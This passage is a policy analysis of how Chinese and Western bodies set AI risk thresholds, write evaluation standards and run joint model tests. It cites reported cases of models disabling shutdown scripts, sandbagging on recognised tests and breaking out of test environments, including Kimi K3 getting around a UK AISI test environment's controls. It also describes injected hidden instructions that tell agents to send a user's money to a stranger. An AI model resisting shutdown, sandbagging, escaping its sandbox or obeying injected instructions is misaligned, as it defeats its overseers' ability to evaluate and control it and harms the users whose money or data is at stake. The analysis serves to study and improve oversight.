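The two sides come closest on biology, but they measure different things for loss of control. The American companies' triggers concern how much AI research a model can do, on the theory that a model able to improve AI could soon advance beyond its overseers' control. Shanghai also tests whether a model copies itself or deceives people. The two approaches would give opposite rankings to an excellent research engineer that never tries to copy itself and a mediocre one that does. The Western frameworks also differ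 from one another on persuasion. OpenAI dropped it from its framework in April 2025, but Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation in version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework that September, and the EU code covers the danger too. Most of the models that Shanghai tested were in the yellow zone for this danger.

Nearly every trigger also depends on a term that nobody has measured. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) argues that "meaningful uplift", a common phrase in company policies on biological weapons, identifies the right danger but is too vague to enforce consistently. "Lowering barriers" has the same weakness. In OpenAI's hacking trigger, the unmeasured term is "reasonably hardened". Kimi K3's takeover of a network would probably not reach the High level, because the network was undefended.

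The EU code comes closest to requiring figures. A provider must define its tiers by measurable capabilities, include at least one tier that current models have not reached, and estimate when its models will exceed the highest tier. But each provider writes its own tiers, so two companies could use quite different figures and both comply. The code is voluntary, though a company that doesn't sign it must show another way that it meets the EU AI Act's binding duties.

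### One biology result, two verdicts

A model's measured risk can depend heavily on what testers compare it with. Suppose a laboratory recruits 300 people with basic scientific training and asks them to plan a harmless procedure that stands in for a difficult step in making a biological weapon. One hundred have only the search tools of 2021, and 10 succeed. Another hundred use the best open-weight model already available, and 24 succeed. The last hundred use a new model whose safeguards the testers have removed, and 30 succeed.

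OpenAI's trigger uses the tools of 2021 as its baseline, so its reviewers would compare the 30% success rate with 10%. A gap that large between groups of this size is very unlikely to be due to chance, so they would probably rate the model High. OpenAI could still offer the model on its own servers with filters and account checks, but it would struggle to justify publishing the weights.

Tse and colleagues want developers to ask what a release adds to the tools and models that people already have, so their reviewers would compare 30 with 24. With 100 people in each group, chance alone often produces a gap of six points, so the trial can't rule out that the new model adds nothing. They consider the added risk minimal when an open model only repeats what is cheap and easy to get elsewhere. But they also want lower thresholds for open weights, which calls for more caution. A reviewer could reasonably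 place the model in the yellow zone and have the weights published in stages.

After the same trial, one reviewer could decide that the weights should stay private and another that they can be published. If the developer never meant to publish the weights, both reviewers would probably allow the model with safeguards, and their disagreement would have no practical effect. This matters for China and the West because Chinese developers are more inclined to publish weights, while OpenAI and Anthropic keep their leading models' weights closed.

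The split is not strictly national. In August 2025, OpenAI researchers used existing models as the baseline when they trained open-weight models for biological and cyber misuse to estimate the worst case. Each baseline also has a drawback. With the 2021 baseline, a company may hold back a model even when anyone can download one that is nearly as capable. With a moving baseline, danger can build up unnoticed, because five releases that each add six points add 30 in total, though none looks alarming by itself. Tse and colleagues recognize this danger and ask developers to review periodically whether the cumulative trend should change the threshold.

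### How China's official framework grades risk

TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework uses a different kind of scale. The committee prepares it under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration, and many of China's leading evaluators and technical institutions contributed to version 2.0, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* reports that this version, from September 2025, introduced principles for grading risk. The grade depends on where people use a system, how intelligent it is, and how widely they use it. *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) keeps these three dimensions and calls for countermeasures to match the grade.

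Of the TC260 grading criteria, only the level of intelligence resembles a capability threshold. Kimi K3 could get a low grade as a translation aid in a small shop and a high one inside a power company, although the weights are identical. OpenAI and Anthropic apply their triggers to the model itself, whatever the customer does with it. A foreign institute therefore couldn't infer from a product's TC260 grade whether OpenAI would rate the underlying model High. The World Internet Conference's November 2026 report, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026*, calls the existing frameworks complementary, which seems fair in this case. The companies' thresholds could guide a model's release and the TC260 grades its use, but neither could replace the other.

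TC260 has moved closer to Western developers' concerns about loss of control with each version. It wrote in 2024 that future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and seek power, and in 2025 it added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. In version 3.0, TC260 writes that AI already shows signs of speeding up its own progress through recursive self-improvement, in which models help build better models. It asks whether the pace and direction of this progress could escape human prediction and control. A similar concern underlies the American triggers on AI research, but the passage sets no level at which anyone must act.

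Version 3.0 also warns about models that deceive the people testing them. Citing industry reports, TC260 describes models that disabled scripts meant to shut them down, models that recognised a test and deliberately performed worse, and models that broke out of test environments into real outside systems to improve their scores. In a case that involved both sides, the Chinese model Kimi K3 got around the controls of a UK AISI test environment in August 2026, a month before version 3.0 came out, according to The Straits Times.

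TC260 concludes that such behaviour makes safety evaluations harder to rely on. It also makes every threshold in the table less reliable, because a model that scores below a threshold may be concealing a capability rather than lacking it. Any shared threshold would therefore need a shared method of checking for concealment, since the models best at deceiving testers would otherwise pass most easily.

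The framework is not law. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* likens the first version to a "toolbox", and the third has the same status. The technology analyst Poe Zhao notes in The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s* that under version 3.0 developers should check safety during training, but no independent evaluator has a legal right to continuing access. The framework may still influence companies. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, explains in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) that regulators can use it as a yardstick when supervising them.

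China has begun drafting a mandatory national standard for the safety of AI agents, according to Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’*. California, by contrast, has required large frontier developers since January 2026 to publish a safety framework and follow it, which gives legal force to thresholds that the companies choose themselves.

### What Chinese companies have promised

At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to set and publish thresholds for severe risks, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below them. Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, was the only Chinese company among the 16. Two other Chinese companies, 01.AI and MiniMax, joined later.

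The original signatories were supposed to publish their frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* later listed twelve developers with published policies, none of them Chinese. Z.ai's clearest step came in November 2026, 21 months after the deadline, when it wrote the open-weight framework with Concordia AI. The framework recommends how developers in general should decide, but it does not name the result at which Z.ai itself would stop.

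Seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, signed a broader set of domestic safety commitments in December 2024 through a state-backed industry alliance. Five others signed an updated version in July 2025. The signatories agreed to test models before and after release and, in the updated version, to pay more attention to misuse in frontier fields. Because the testing commitments only require companies to run tests, a company can meet them regardless of the results.

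In 2025 CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, evaluated 15 code-writing models from Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen series and judged two high risk. One of its concerns was how often people without professional training could get complete attack code from a model. OpenAI's biology trigger also concerns what novices can do with a model, so Chinese evaluators already use measures that a Western tester would recognise, but developers' results are harder to find. Zhang and colleagues mention reports that DeepSeek tested its models for self-copying and hacking but didn't publish the evaluations. The Straits Times' *China's AI agents can lie and scheme* likewise finds that Chinese companies disclose less about safety than American ones. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a Chinese developer has an internal threshold much like OpenAI's.

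### Whether a fixed threshold can last

Liu Chong thinks Washington and Beijing should not begin with thresholds. He heads a centre for science, technology and strategy at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a think tank linked to China's Ministry of State Security. He argued this in September 2026, just after Trump and Xi agreed to open a channel on AI incidents. *AI 기술 패권 경쟁속 중국 '위험 공통언어 만들자 美에 제안*, by the Korean journalist 최헌규 (Choi Heon-kyu), summarises his argument from a *South China Morning Post* report.

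Liu argues that AI changes too fast for anyone to draw a clear line between safe and dangerous. He wants a system that raises or lowers the level of response as the risk changes, rather than abstract red lines. Governments, companies and researchers would first need common terms and criteria for how much autonomy is dangerous, which behaviour counts as a security incident, and when growing risk means that developers should slow or stop training. The two countries wouldn't need to share model weights or adopt the same industrial policy, and the arrangement could survive even if their rivalry got worse.

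The record so far partly supports him. Chinese and American models were taking over simulated networks within a year of Shanghai's finding that no model had crossed its yellow line for hacking. Western thresholds are also less fixed than they look. OpenAI's framework lets the company adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Liu's plan also suits Beijing, since he wants American companies, whose leading models are mostly closed, to disclose risks first. Chinese developers could match them by publishing their own test results, which open weights do not reveal.

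The argument for a fixed trigger is that a developer should decide what to do before it knows the result. Once a model is finished, the company has spent the money and has a release date in mind, so it has reason to decide that the risk has changed, and a flexible system lets it do so. Zhang and colleagues, several of whom work at Tsinghua, Fudan and Tongji universities, want Chinese regulators to make developers commit in advance to tests, thresholds and safeguards. They compare this to building codes that prevent fires, rather than fire escapes that limit the losses. They think this approach would fit the prevention and monitoring phases of China's existing emergency system, so Beijing wouldn't have to import a foreign model of regulation.

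Common terms can also hide disagreement. Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University, writing on military AI, proposes explicit red lines against AI deciding by itself to use nuclear weapons or attacking nuclear command systems. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* reports that he also wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control", because otherwise both countries could use the same words to justify different degrees of autonomy. Liu would presumably agree about the definition, but one precise enough to prevent that would contain a threshold, and so would any useful answer to Liu's question about when to stop training.

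The dispute is therefore more about who may move a threshold, and how often, than about whether to have one. Governments could fix a level for a year and then review it, much as TC260 has issued a new version of its framework every September since 2024. Developers would then know the level before testing their models. The reviews would also need a fixed baseline, like the 2021 tools that OpenAI measures against, so that governments didn't accept whatever had become normal each year.

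The two sides are closer on how much harm counts as a catastrophe. Zhang and colleagues define an AI catastrophe as one that could be expected to cause at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage. They find this consistent with both the top tier in China's disaster relief plan and the definition of catastrophic risk in California's law. Officials in Beijing and Sacramento could probably agree on the outcome they want to prevent. They would still need testers to work out what score on a biology trial, or how many network takeovers in ten attempts, makes that outcome likely enough to justify holding a model back.

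## Evaluation standards in ISO/IEC and the ITU

Officials who want test scores to be comparable between Beijing and Sacramento would normally turn to a standards committee. The main one for AI is SC 42, a joint subcommittee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). It first met in Beijing in April 2018, and China, the United States and many European countries vote in it. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, also writes AI standards. Because both sides already have seats, these committees may be the easiest route to common tests, depending on what they can write, how fast, and whether members use the result at home.

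### How SC 42 makes a standard

Each country votes through its national standards body. The Standardization Administration of China (SAC), a government agency, votes for China, and the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), a private non-profit organisation, votes for the United States. An early membership list from ISO/IEC JTC 1, SC 42's parent committee, also names the British Standards Institution for the United Kingdom, AFNOR for France and DIN for Germany. By September 2025 SC 42 had 49 voting members, 26 observers and more than 800 experts (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, *SC 42 Business Plan 2025*, 2025).

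Members first vote on whether to take up a proposed project. Experts in a working group then write drafts, and the national bodies comment on them. Finally, the members vote on the finished text. ISO's rules require approval by at least two-thirds of the votes that voting members cast, so neither China nor the United States can pass or block a text alone. The AI testing texts are *technical specifications*, which go through fewer rounds than full international standards and suit fields where methods are still changing.

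The final vote and publication of an ISO/IEC document are fairly quick, but getting to that vote takes much longer. Members voted on ISO/IEC TS 42119-2, an overview of AI testing, between 9 June and 4 August 2025 (ISO/IEC, 2025), and it was published that November. The meeting history in ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024) shows that SC 42 approved the project for its management standard, ISO/IEC 42001, in October 2020, and the standard was published in December 2023. In April 2022, the committee agreed to ballot a proposal on verifying and validating AI systems. A text with almost the same title was in its second final draft in 2026 (ISO/IEC, 2026).

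Members agreed to that ballot before ChatGPT existed. By comparison, UK AISI tested two versions of Mythos Preview weeks apart, and the success rate on The Last Ones doubled between them.

The US standards agency NIST is trying to save time with "zero drafts", texts that it prepares and opens for comment before the formal process starts. ANSI (2026) described the pilot in a Chinese-language newsletter, so technical news still travels between the two countries' standards communities. A zero draft could shorten the early argument over wording, but the national votes would still follow.

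### China's share of the work

China convenes one of SC 42's eleven working groups (counting those shared with other committees), the one on computational approaches to AI. Ireland convenes three, and both convenors of the testing group come from the United Kingdom. ANSI runs the secretariat, and ISO lists an American, Wael Diab, as chair until the end of 2027.

More than 100 Chinese experts take part in SC 42, the ISO/IEC subcommittee on AI, according to SESEC's *Report on the Second Standards Week of SAC/TC28/SC42* (2025). SESEC, a European-funded project that follows standards work in China, says these experts led six published international standards and are leading five more in preparation. SC 42 had 40 published standards and 61 active projects a few months earlier, which would put China's share at about one in seven published standards and one in twelve active projects. SESEC also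 says that China convenes the group on data, but SC 42 itself lists an American as convenor.

These counts don't show how much influence China has. A country that leads a project supplies people to manage and edit the text, but other members can rewrite it or vote it down. A published standard may also go unused. And Chinese bodies have a reason to join projects regardless of their importance, because in 2024 the industry ministry set a target of helping to develop at least 20 international AI standards by 2026.

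Most of the eleven Chinese-led texts concern data quality, computing and the performance of ordinary machine learning. The two closest to frontier safety cover the controllability of automated systems and the risks of generative AI. None of the eleven has hacking or weapons in its title.

Votes add little evidence. *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary* (2024) treats unanimity as the norm and lists only the exceptions. Members seem to settle most disagreements before a plenary votes, which suggests a working relationship but doesn't show who gave way.

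The people who know most about frontier risks may also be outside SC 42. ANSI's *China Announces Action Plan for Global AI Governance* (2025) explains that TC260, which writes China's AI Safety Governance Framework, is the Chinese counterpart of SC 27, the international committee on information security. A separate Chinese committee deals with SC 42. The outside organisations with access to SC 42's documents include the European Commission, the OECD and the benchmarking group MLCommons, but no AI safety institute. CAISI or UK AISI staff could still join SC 42 through their national delegations.

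### The ITU

The ITU's members are governments, but companies and research institutes can join its technical work and do much of the drafting. The ITU calls its standards *recommendations*. For most technical recommendations, a study group agrees on a text, and members then have four weeks to comment. If nobody raises a substantial objection, the text becomes a recommendation without a formal vote of governments.

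Chinese companies and CAICT submit many of the proposals on AI. At a strategy meeting in Beijing in April 2026, Huawei reported on SC 42 and CAICT on the ITU, according to SESEC's *SAC/SC42 (Artificial Intelligence) April Updates* (2026). The number of Chinese proposals is an even poorer guide to influence in the ITU than in SC 42. A recommendation can pass because no Western member cared enough to object, and passing it doesn't mean that any Western laboratory will follow it.

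The ITU's work on testing AI includes benchmarking in its Study Group 21, which was developed further at a workshop during a summit in Geneva in July 2026. Brookings reports that CAICT launched an initiative at the same summit asking organisations worldwide to pool their evaluation capabilities and benchmarking resources. CAICT already runs its own test platform, Fangsheng, so it has something to contribute. A Western institute that joined would want to know who chooses the tasks, who sees the scores and whether the shared tests include hacking or biology. Without those terms, the initiative is a non-binding invitation to cooperate.

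### What the testing standards ask for

ISO/IEC 42119 is a series of standards on testing AI, adapted from ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119, an older series on testing ordinary software. ISO/IEC (2025) describes the first published part, Part 2, as following a "risk-based approach", in which testers work out what could go wrong with a system and choose techniques to match. According to a summary of Part 2, standardised test records can support audits, submissions to regulators and safety cases. The Venice scientists wanted developers to submit safety cases, so a common form of record would be useful to both sides.

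Two parts still in preparation are closer to what safety institutes do. Part 7, on red teaming, was registered as a project in April 2025 (ISO/IEC, 2025), and the testing company SGS still listed it as under development in *Announcing the ISO/IEC 42119 Series* (2026). The guidance is to be "technology-agnostic", so the same text would have to cover both a bank's credit-scoring system and Kimi K3.

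Singapore proposed Part 8, on generative AI. SC 42 considered it in April 2026 at a meeting of more than 250 experts in Singapore, according to Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026). The United States, the United Kingdom and China attended, according to IDM's *Singapore pushes global GenAI testing benchmark* (2026). Part 8 is now an approved project, and ISO/IEC reports that a working group has prepared a draft. The table covers these texts and the management standard, ISO/IEC 42001.

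| Standard | Stage reached | What it asks for | Dangerous capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42119-2, overview of testing | Published November 2025 | Identify the risks, choose test techniques to match | Depends on the risks the tester identifies |
| 42119-3, verification and validation | Second final draft, 2026 | Check a system through formal methods, simulation and evaluation | Not named in its scope |
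| 42119-7, red teaming | In preparation | Define objectives and routes of attack, then plan and run the exercise | Not named in its scope |
| 42119-8, generative text systems | Working group draft | Assess quality, including by red teaming, then interpret and document the results | Covers safety as part of quality, without naming specific dangers |
| 42001, management systems | Published December 2023 | Set up and keep improving a process for managing AI | No test of any capability |

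Part 8 is the most promising for frontier models, but it covers "prompt-based text-to-text systems", meaning systems that answer written requests in writing. That scope suits a question about handling a virus better than it suits The Last Ones, in which the model runs commands on a network and reacts to what it finds. A working group could broaden the scope to cover such agents, or SC 42 could start another part for them, which would require another ballot and more drafting.

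The published scopes don't specify the number of attempts, the token budget or the scoring rule, so two laboratories could both follow Part 2 and still reach opposite findings on Kimi K3. A reader could at least see why from the laboratories' records.

ISO/IEC 42001 is further from a frontier test because it sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI, including how it assigns responsibility, assesses risks and corrects problems. Certifiers can audit a company against it. A companion standard from July 2025, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for the certifiers, which is separate from accrediting a laboratory to run a particular test. A Chinese developer and an American one could both be certified while using different thresholds for cyberattacks, or no thresholds at all.

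SC 42's plans do not suggest that a standard on dangerous capabilities is close. The working group that China convenes lists a "potential AGI related topic" in its 2025 business plan, among its ideas for five or more years ahead. AGI (artificial general intelligence) usually means AI that matches people across most intellectual work. The testing group's long-range list included systems that keep learning after release and tools for testing AI, but no tests for hacking or biological misuse.

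### What happens to a standard at home

The Chinese-led project ISO/IEC TS 25568, on addressing the risks of generative AI systems, gives a better idea of how far international drafting aligns practice across countries. Alibaba Cloud staff contribute to it and are also the main drafters of a proposed Chinese national standard on the same subject.

China leads work on the international text but plans to follow a different one at home. SESEC reports that at a meeting in December 2025, an Alibaba Cloud expert said the national version would borrow the international framework. But the expert said the technical specifications were unlikely to work directly in China, and the changes would be too large for the national version to count even as a modified adoption. Many of the Chinese experts present wanted to publish the national version before the international one was finished.

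China's existing standard on managing AI risk, GB/T 46347, also takes its account of the risk management process from an international standard, ISO/IEC 23894, which Europe has adopted. It adds its own method for grading risks and a method for scoring how well organisations manage them. SESEC expects European companies that already comply with the EU AI Act to find significant overlap. This is convergence on how companies organise their work, not on what counts as a dangerous model.

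China has gone ahead by itself on testing large models. In December 2025 it published GB/T 45288.2, a national standard on evaluation metrics and methods, as part of what its drafters call the country's first national evaluation framework for such models. Siemens was the only foreign company to help develop it. Yang Lei of the China Electronics Standardization Institute, which runs the Chinese committee behind this work, told the December meeting that China had relied on testing methods from abroad and was moving towards a "closed-loop" system with domestic chips, models and evaluations.

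China's domestic programme is also growing fast. The number of planned AI standards rose from 280 to 344 in the second half of 2025, while SC 42 added 17 projects in the year to September 2025. The figures aren't directly comparable, since the Chinese count includes standards for single industries, but they help to explain why Chinese companies might not wait for international standards. SESEC also warns that voluntary Chinese standards often become requirements for market entry in practice. If Chinese laboratories build their tools around a national test first, switching to an international one later will cost them more.

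Western members do not always adopt international texts unchanged either. Europe has its own committee, CEN-CENELEC JTC 21, which works with SC 42 on some projects and writes standards to support EU law. An international text on frontier testing would therefore need further decisions in both Brussels and Beijing before companies in either place had much obligation to follow it.

### Companies that wrote a standard together

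Chinese and American companies have also drafted standards together outside ISO and the ITU. In Shanghai in 2024, the World Digital Technology Academy (WDTA) unveiled security requirements for large language model supply chains. Ant, Baidu and Tencent worked on them with Google, Meta and Microsoft, according to AI Insights' *China and the US Collaborate on Groundbreaking AI Security Standards*. The Cloud Security Alliance's Greater China branch and Nanyang Technological University in Singapore also helped draft and review them.

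The requirements cover a model's whole life cycle and aim to prevent data leaks, tampering with the model, and suppliers breaking the rules. They are useful protections for a bank that buys a chatbot, but meeting them would not show whether the model can take over a company's network. The academy moved closer to evaluation in April 2024 with two companion standards on security testing, one for generative AI applications and one for language models.

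The project's participants were companies and research bodies, and neither government committed itself to anything, although AI Insights presents the project as a collaboration between China and the United States. Peter Major, who chaired the UN Commission on Science and Technology for Development at the time, endorsed it, but his endorsement is weaker than his title suggests because he was also the academy's honorary chairman. The article does not name any company that had adopted the requirements or describe any model tested against them.

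The case still shows that engineers from rival companies can agree on a security text without waiting for a formal committee. It provides little evidence about whether they could agree on a threshold that might delay one of their own products, since a list of supplier controls doesn't require them to set such a threshold.

### The Seoul summit

ISO, IEC and the ITU tried to give their AI work more political weight at the International AI Standards Summit in Seoul on 2 and 3 December 2025. About 270 people from 49 countries attended, according to ITU's *Outcome of the International AI Standards Summit 2025* (2026). Session topics included risk management, cybersecurity and conformity assessment.

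In the resulting Seoul Statement, the three organisations committed to take more account of how AI affects people and society, deepen their understanding of how standards relate to human rights, strengthen a broad community of participants, and work with companies to build skills. These commitments bind only the three organisations. They do not include a test for frontier models, a date for producing one, or a promise by any government to use it.

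The follow-up has mostly concerned access to information and training. ITU's *AI for Good Member States Briefing 2026* (2026) describes an exchange that the three organisations run together, with a database, a news and networking service, and training planned for 2026. The database predates the summit and covers more than 700 AI standards and technical reports, according to Digital Watch's *High-level AI Standards panel*. A tester in Singapore or Nairobi could use it to find existing standards, but it won't help her choose between two incompatible tests. There is also no agreed frontier test for the database to include.

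### What Washington and Beijing want from the committees

The Trump administration treats standards bodies as a place to compete with China. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 calls on Washington to use its position in diplomatic and standards bodies to counter authoritarian influence, and says Chinese companies have tried to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. CAISI also has the task of ensuring US "dominance" of international standards. This policy keeps Americans on the committees, because they must take part to have influence, but it gives them little reason to welcome a good Chinese draft.

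In June 2026 the US administration set up a framework under which developers can voluntarily give the government up to 30 days of access to a model before release. Brookings reports that the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA lead the framework, while NIST, the US standards agency, has only a consultative role. So even if NIST's experts agreed on a test with their Chinese counterparts in SC 42, the agencies that decide which models the framework covers could keep using their own classified process.

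China says it prefers governance centred on the United Nations. A Global AI Governance Action Plan released in Shanghai in July 2025 calls for faster work on safety standards through the ITU, ISO and IEC, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025). Concordia AI cautions that the plan was issued in the name of the World AI Conference, not directly by the central government, and names no body to carry it out. Officials also have commercial aims. In June 2026 a senior official from the industry ministry urged experts on AI agents to align with international standards and to promote Chinese ones abroad, according to SESEC's *Summary of China’s SAC/TC28 Standards Week of 2026* (2026).

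A UN setting would give more governments a say, but it might not make frontier testing a priority. During consultations for the UN's July 2026 dialogue on AI, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. China is also setting up another forum, the World AI Cooperation Organization, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement that month. If it takes up standards, the work could be spread across one more committee, and fewer Chinese and Western experts could end up on the same ones.

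### Whether the committees are the easiest route

The best argument for SC 42 is that countries do not have to negotiate who may attend. China and the United States accept its voting rules, and their experts already edit texts together. A small country such as Singapore can also make proposals that the two rivals would be reluctant to accept from each other. The scientists' statements on red lines have no comparable procedure for turning them into an agreed method. A published standard would also remain in place if CAISI's staff changed or US-China relations briefly worsened.

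The committees draft slowly, which is a serious weakness for anything that depends on the current state of the models. A standard that fixed a token budget in 2026 might be badly out of date by the time members voted on it. General wording is partly a sensible response to this, and it also protects the tests, since a detailed hacking exercise in a public standard would soon be in models' training data. The committees are therefore a poor place to agree on tasks. They are also a poor place to agree on thresholds, since even Western developers disagree about those.

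They are better suited to the parts of an evaluation that change slowly. Part 8 already covers how to interpret and document results. It could also require every tester to report the choices behind a score, such as the safeguards in force and the number of attempts, much as the Singapore Consensus recommends. Laboratories in Shanghai and London would still choose their own tasks and keep them private if necessary, but readers could tell whether results of "one in ten" and "none in one" reflect different models or only different tests.

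A reporting rule in Part 8 would be a modest form of convergence, and it would still depend on Chinese and Western members using the text at home. The generative AI project suggests that Chinese drafters are more willing to borrow a framework than its technical details, so a reporting rule should be easier to adopt than a common test. Part 8 is still a draft, so members can propose such a rule now without starting a new project.

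## Joint tests by the international network of safety institutes

Since 2024, a group of government institutes that does not include China has run tests together, rather than agreeing on a text and then testing separately, as members of a standards committee do. The group's reports cover what went wrong as well as the scores, and are the best public evidence on whether laboratories that share a test also get the same result.

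### Ten members, none of them Chinese

The group began in San Francisco on 21 November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its founders were institutes and government offices from Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. In its mission statement, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) described its members as technical organisations that would help governments and the public understand the risks of advanced AI and suggest ways to reduce them.

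A year later the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), and Britain became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to the pace of AI development. The members dropped the word "safety" from the name, as the British and American institutes had already done with theirs.

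The network's membership did not change when its name did. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), an account of the network's July 2026 meeting in Seoul, lists the same ten members. The network's announcements from December 2025 to July 2026 mention no observers and no invitation to China. An invitation would also fit poorly with the American position. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) lists "counter authoritarian influence" among CAISI's aims in the network. China's CnAISDA therefore has to deal with the members one at a time.

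### What the institutes tested

The network's joint testing started with a pilot in November 2024, when the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B for general knowledge, multilingual ability and a tendency to invent answers. Two larger exercises followed in 2025. The second had one strand on fraud and data leaks and another on hacking.

| | Multilingual safeguards, early 2025 | Agents: fraud and data leaks, mid-2025 | Agents: hacking, mid-2025 |
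|---|---|---|---|
| Institutes | Nine members, led by Singapore | Nine members, led by Singapore | UK AISI, the EU AI Office and Australia ran the tests; Canada, Kenya and South Korea helped to analyse them |
| Models | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Two, unnamed | Two openly released models, unnamed |
| Tasks | About 700 prompts | 156 tasks | 119 hacking puzzles |
| Languages | Ten, including Mandarin and Cantonese | Nine, including Mandarin | Not part of the comparison |
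| Runs | One per language | One per model and language | Ten attempts per puzzle at each setting |
| Scoring | One AI judge, then people | Two AI judges and people | Whether the model found a hidden string |

The United States was the only member absent from both 2025 exercises, although CAISI supplied the software version of one hacking benchmark. Neither model in the multilingual round was Chinese. The agent report does not name the models tested, so outsiders can't tell whether any were Chinese.

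*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the multilingual round. The institutes asked the two models for help with crimes, breaches of privacy and copyright violations, and tried to trick them into ignoring their instructions. On average, human raters found 85.1 per cent of one model's responses acceptable and 73.7 per cent of the other's. Most languages scored slightly below English. The Australian team, which handled Mandarin, found only about two-thirds of the responses to the trick prompts acceptable.

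The next round tested agents with tools such as email or a file reader. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes three kinds of task in the fraud and data strand. In the first, the user openly asked for something harmful. In the second, the user made an innocent request, but a file or web page contained a hidden instruction, such as to send the user's money to a stranger. In the third, the user made an innocent request that an agent could easily handle unsafely, such as posting a batch of tweets, one of which contained a password. On average across languages, the larger model behaved safely in about 46 per cent of tasks and the smaller one in about 23 per cent.

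In the hacking tests, the models had to break into small systems or decode files to find a hidden string. In one set of runs, the stronger model solved about 68 per cent of attempts on InterCode, the easier benchmark, and about 11 per cent on Cybench, a set of professional-level puzzles.

Some members have since run tests in pairs. The Singapore AI Safety Institute and Korea AI Safety Institute (2026) jointly tested whether agents leak data during routine work, when nobody is attacking them. The 2025 exercise had shown that avoiding such leaks is hard for agents and that raters disagree about it. The British and American members also assessed Kimi K3 together in July 2026.

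### How one test produces several scores

Differences can enter at every stage, starting with translation. In the multilingual round, a translator putting a prompt into Malay also changed the English word "Hello" to "Helo". The model then refused to translate the word into Spanish because it wasn't English. Another prompt asked for help to "forge" someone's handwriting, but the Malay version used a neutral word for "copy", which made the request look more innocent.

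The right response to a prompt can also depend on national law. One Cantonese prompt tested whether a model would help infringe the copyright in T.S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. The Canadian reviewers pointed out that the copyright had expired in Canada in 2016, so helping would have been legal there.

Tests of agents are also harder to translate, because the tools need translating as well as the request. If a translator changes a name in the task but not in the tool that looks it up, the tool finds nothing. In Telugu, the larger model failed for technical reasons in about 14 per cent of the data-leak tasks, compared with 1.3 per cent in English. Such failures can make a model look safer. The Canadian team found that hidden instructions worked less often in Farsi than in English, probably because the models were worse at following them, and expects the models to become less safe in Farsi as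 they improve. The smaller model's Mandarin results are also hard to interpret. It passed 48 per cent of the innocent data-handling tasks in Mandarin but only 12 per cent in English, mainly because its tool calls kept failing in English.

Faults in the computer environment where the model works can also distort results. Seah and colleagues describe an InterCode puzzle whose instructions referred to a file as "encrypt.txt" when it was really "encrypt.py", which directly caused four of ten attempts to fail. In another puzzle, the model had to download a file that opened normally in a web browser but that the test machine could not reach. Both models failed all ten attempts. A keyword search found signs of such faults in 40 per cent of the weaker model's failed attempts and 13 per cent of the stronger one's. A more capable model might have found a way round them, so a tester who didn't read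 the logs could wrongly attribute these failures to the model's lack of ability.

Results also depend on settings such as *temperature*, which controls how freely a model departs from its most likely next word. When the testers raised it from 0.55 to 1.15 on InterCode, the stronger model tried many more different actions, but its average score fell by about 39 per cent. The weaker model hardly changed, apparently because two other settings restricted it to its most likely words at each step, which limited the effect of temperature. Two laboratories could therefore agree on the temperature and still run quite different tests. The report's closing summary mistakenly swaps the two models, attributing each one's results to the other.

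The effect of temperature also depends on the task. In the fraud and data strand, South Korea varied the larger model's temperature between 0 and 1, with five runs at each step, and found no significant difference.

Doubling the limit of 2.5 million tokens produced almost no extra successes on Cybench, even though the stronger model had run out of tokens in about 81 per cent of its failed attempts. The model mostly used the additional tokens to repeat itself. Seah and colleagues warn that this may not hold for more capable models, and UK AISI expects a higher limit to help on The Last Ones.

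Removing one of the tools for running commands had a similar result. Scores fell only slightly because the models found other ways to run the same commands, but this took far more tokens. On InterCode, removing the Python tool multiplied the stronger model's token use by 13 and the weaker model's by 120. A laboratory with a small token budget might therefore see a large drop in scores where one with a large budget sees hardly any.

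Repeated attempts help to separate these effects from chance. The weaker model solved 45 of the 79 InterCode puzzles in some attempts and failed them in others. With a single attempt per puzzle, more than half the results would have depended on luck. The scoring rule also matters, because a puzzle solved in three of ten attempts counts as 0.3 if testers average the attempts, but as a full success if they require only one success. In these tests, the uncertainty shrank over the first five attempts and then levelled off.

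### Who decides that an answer is safe

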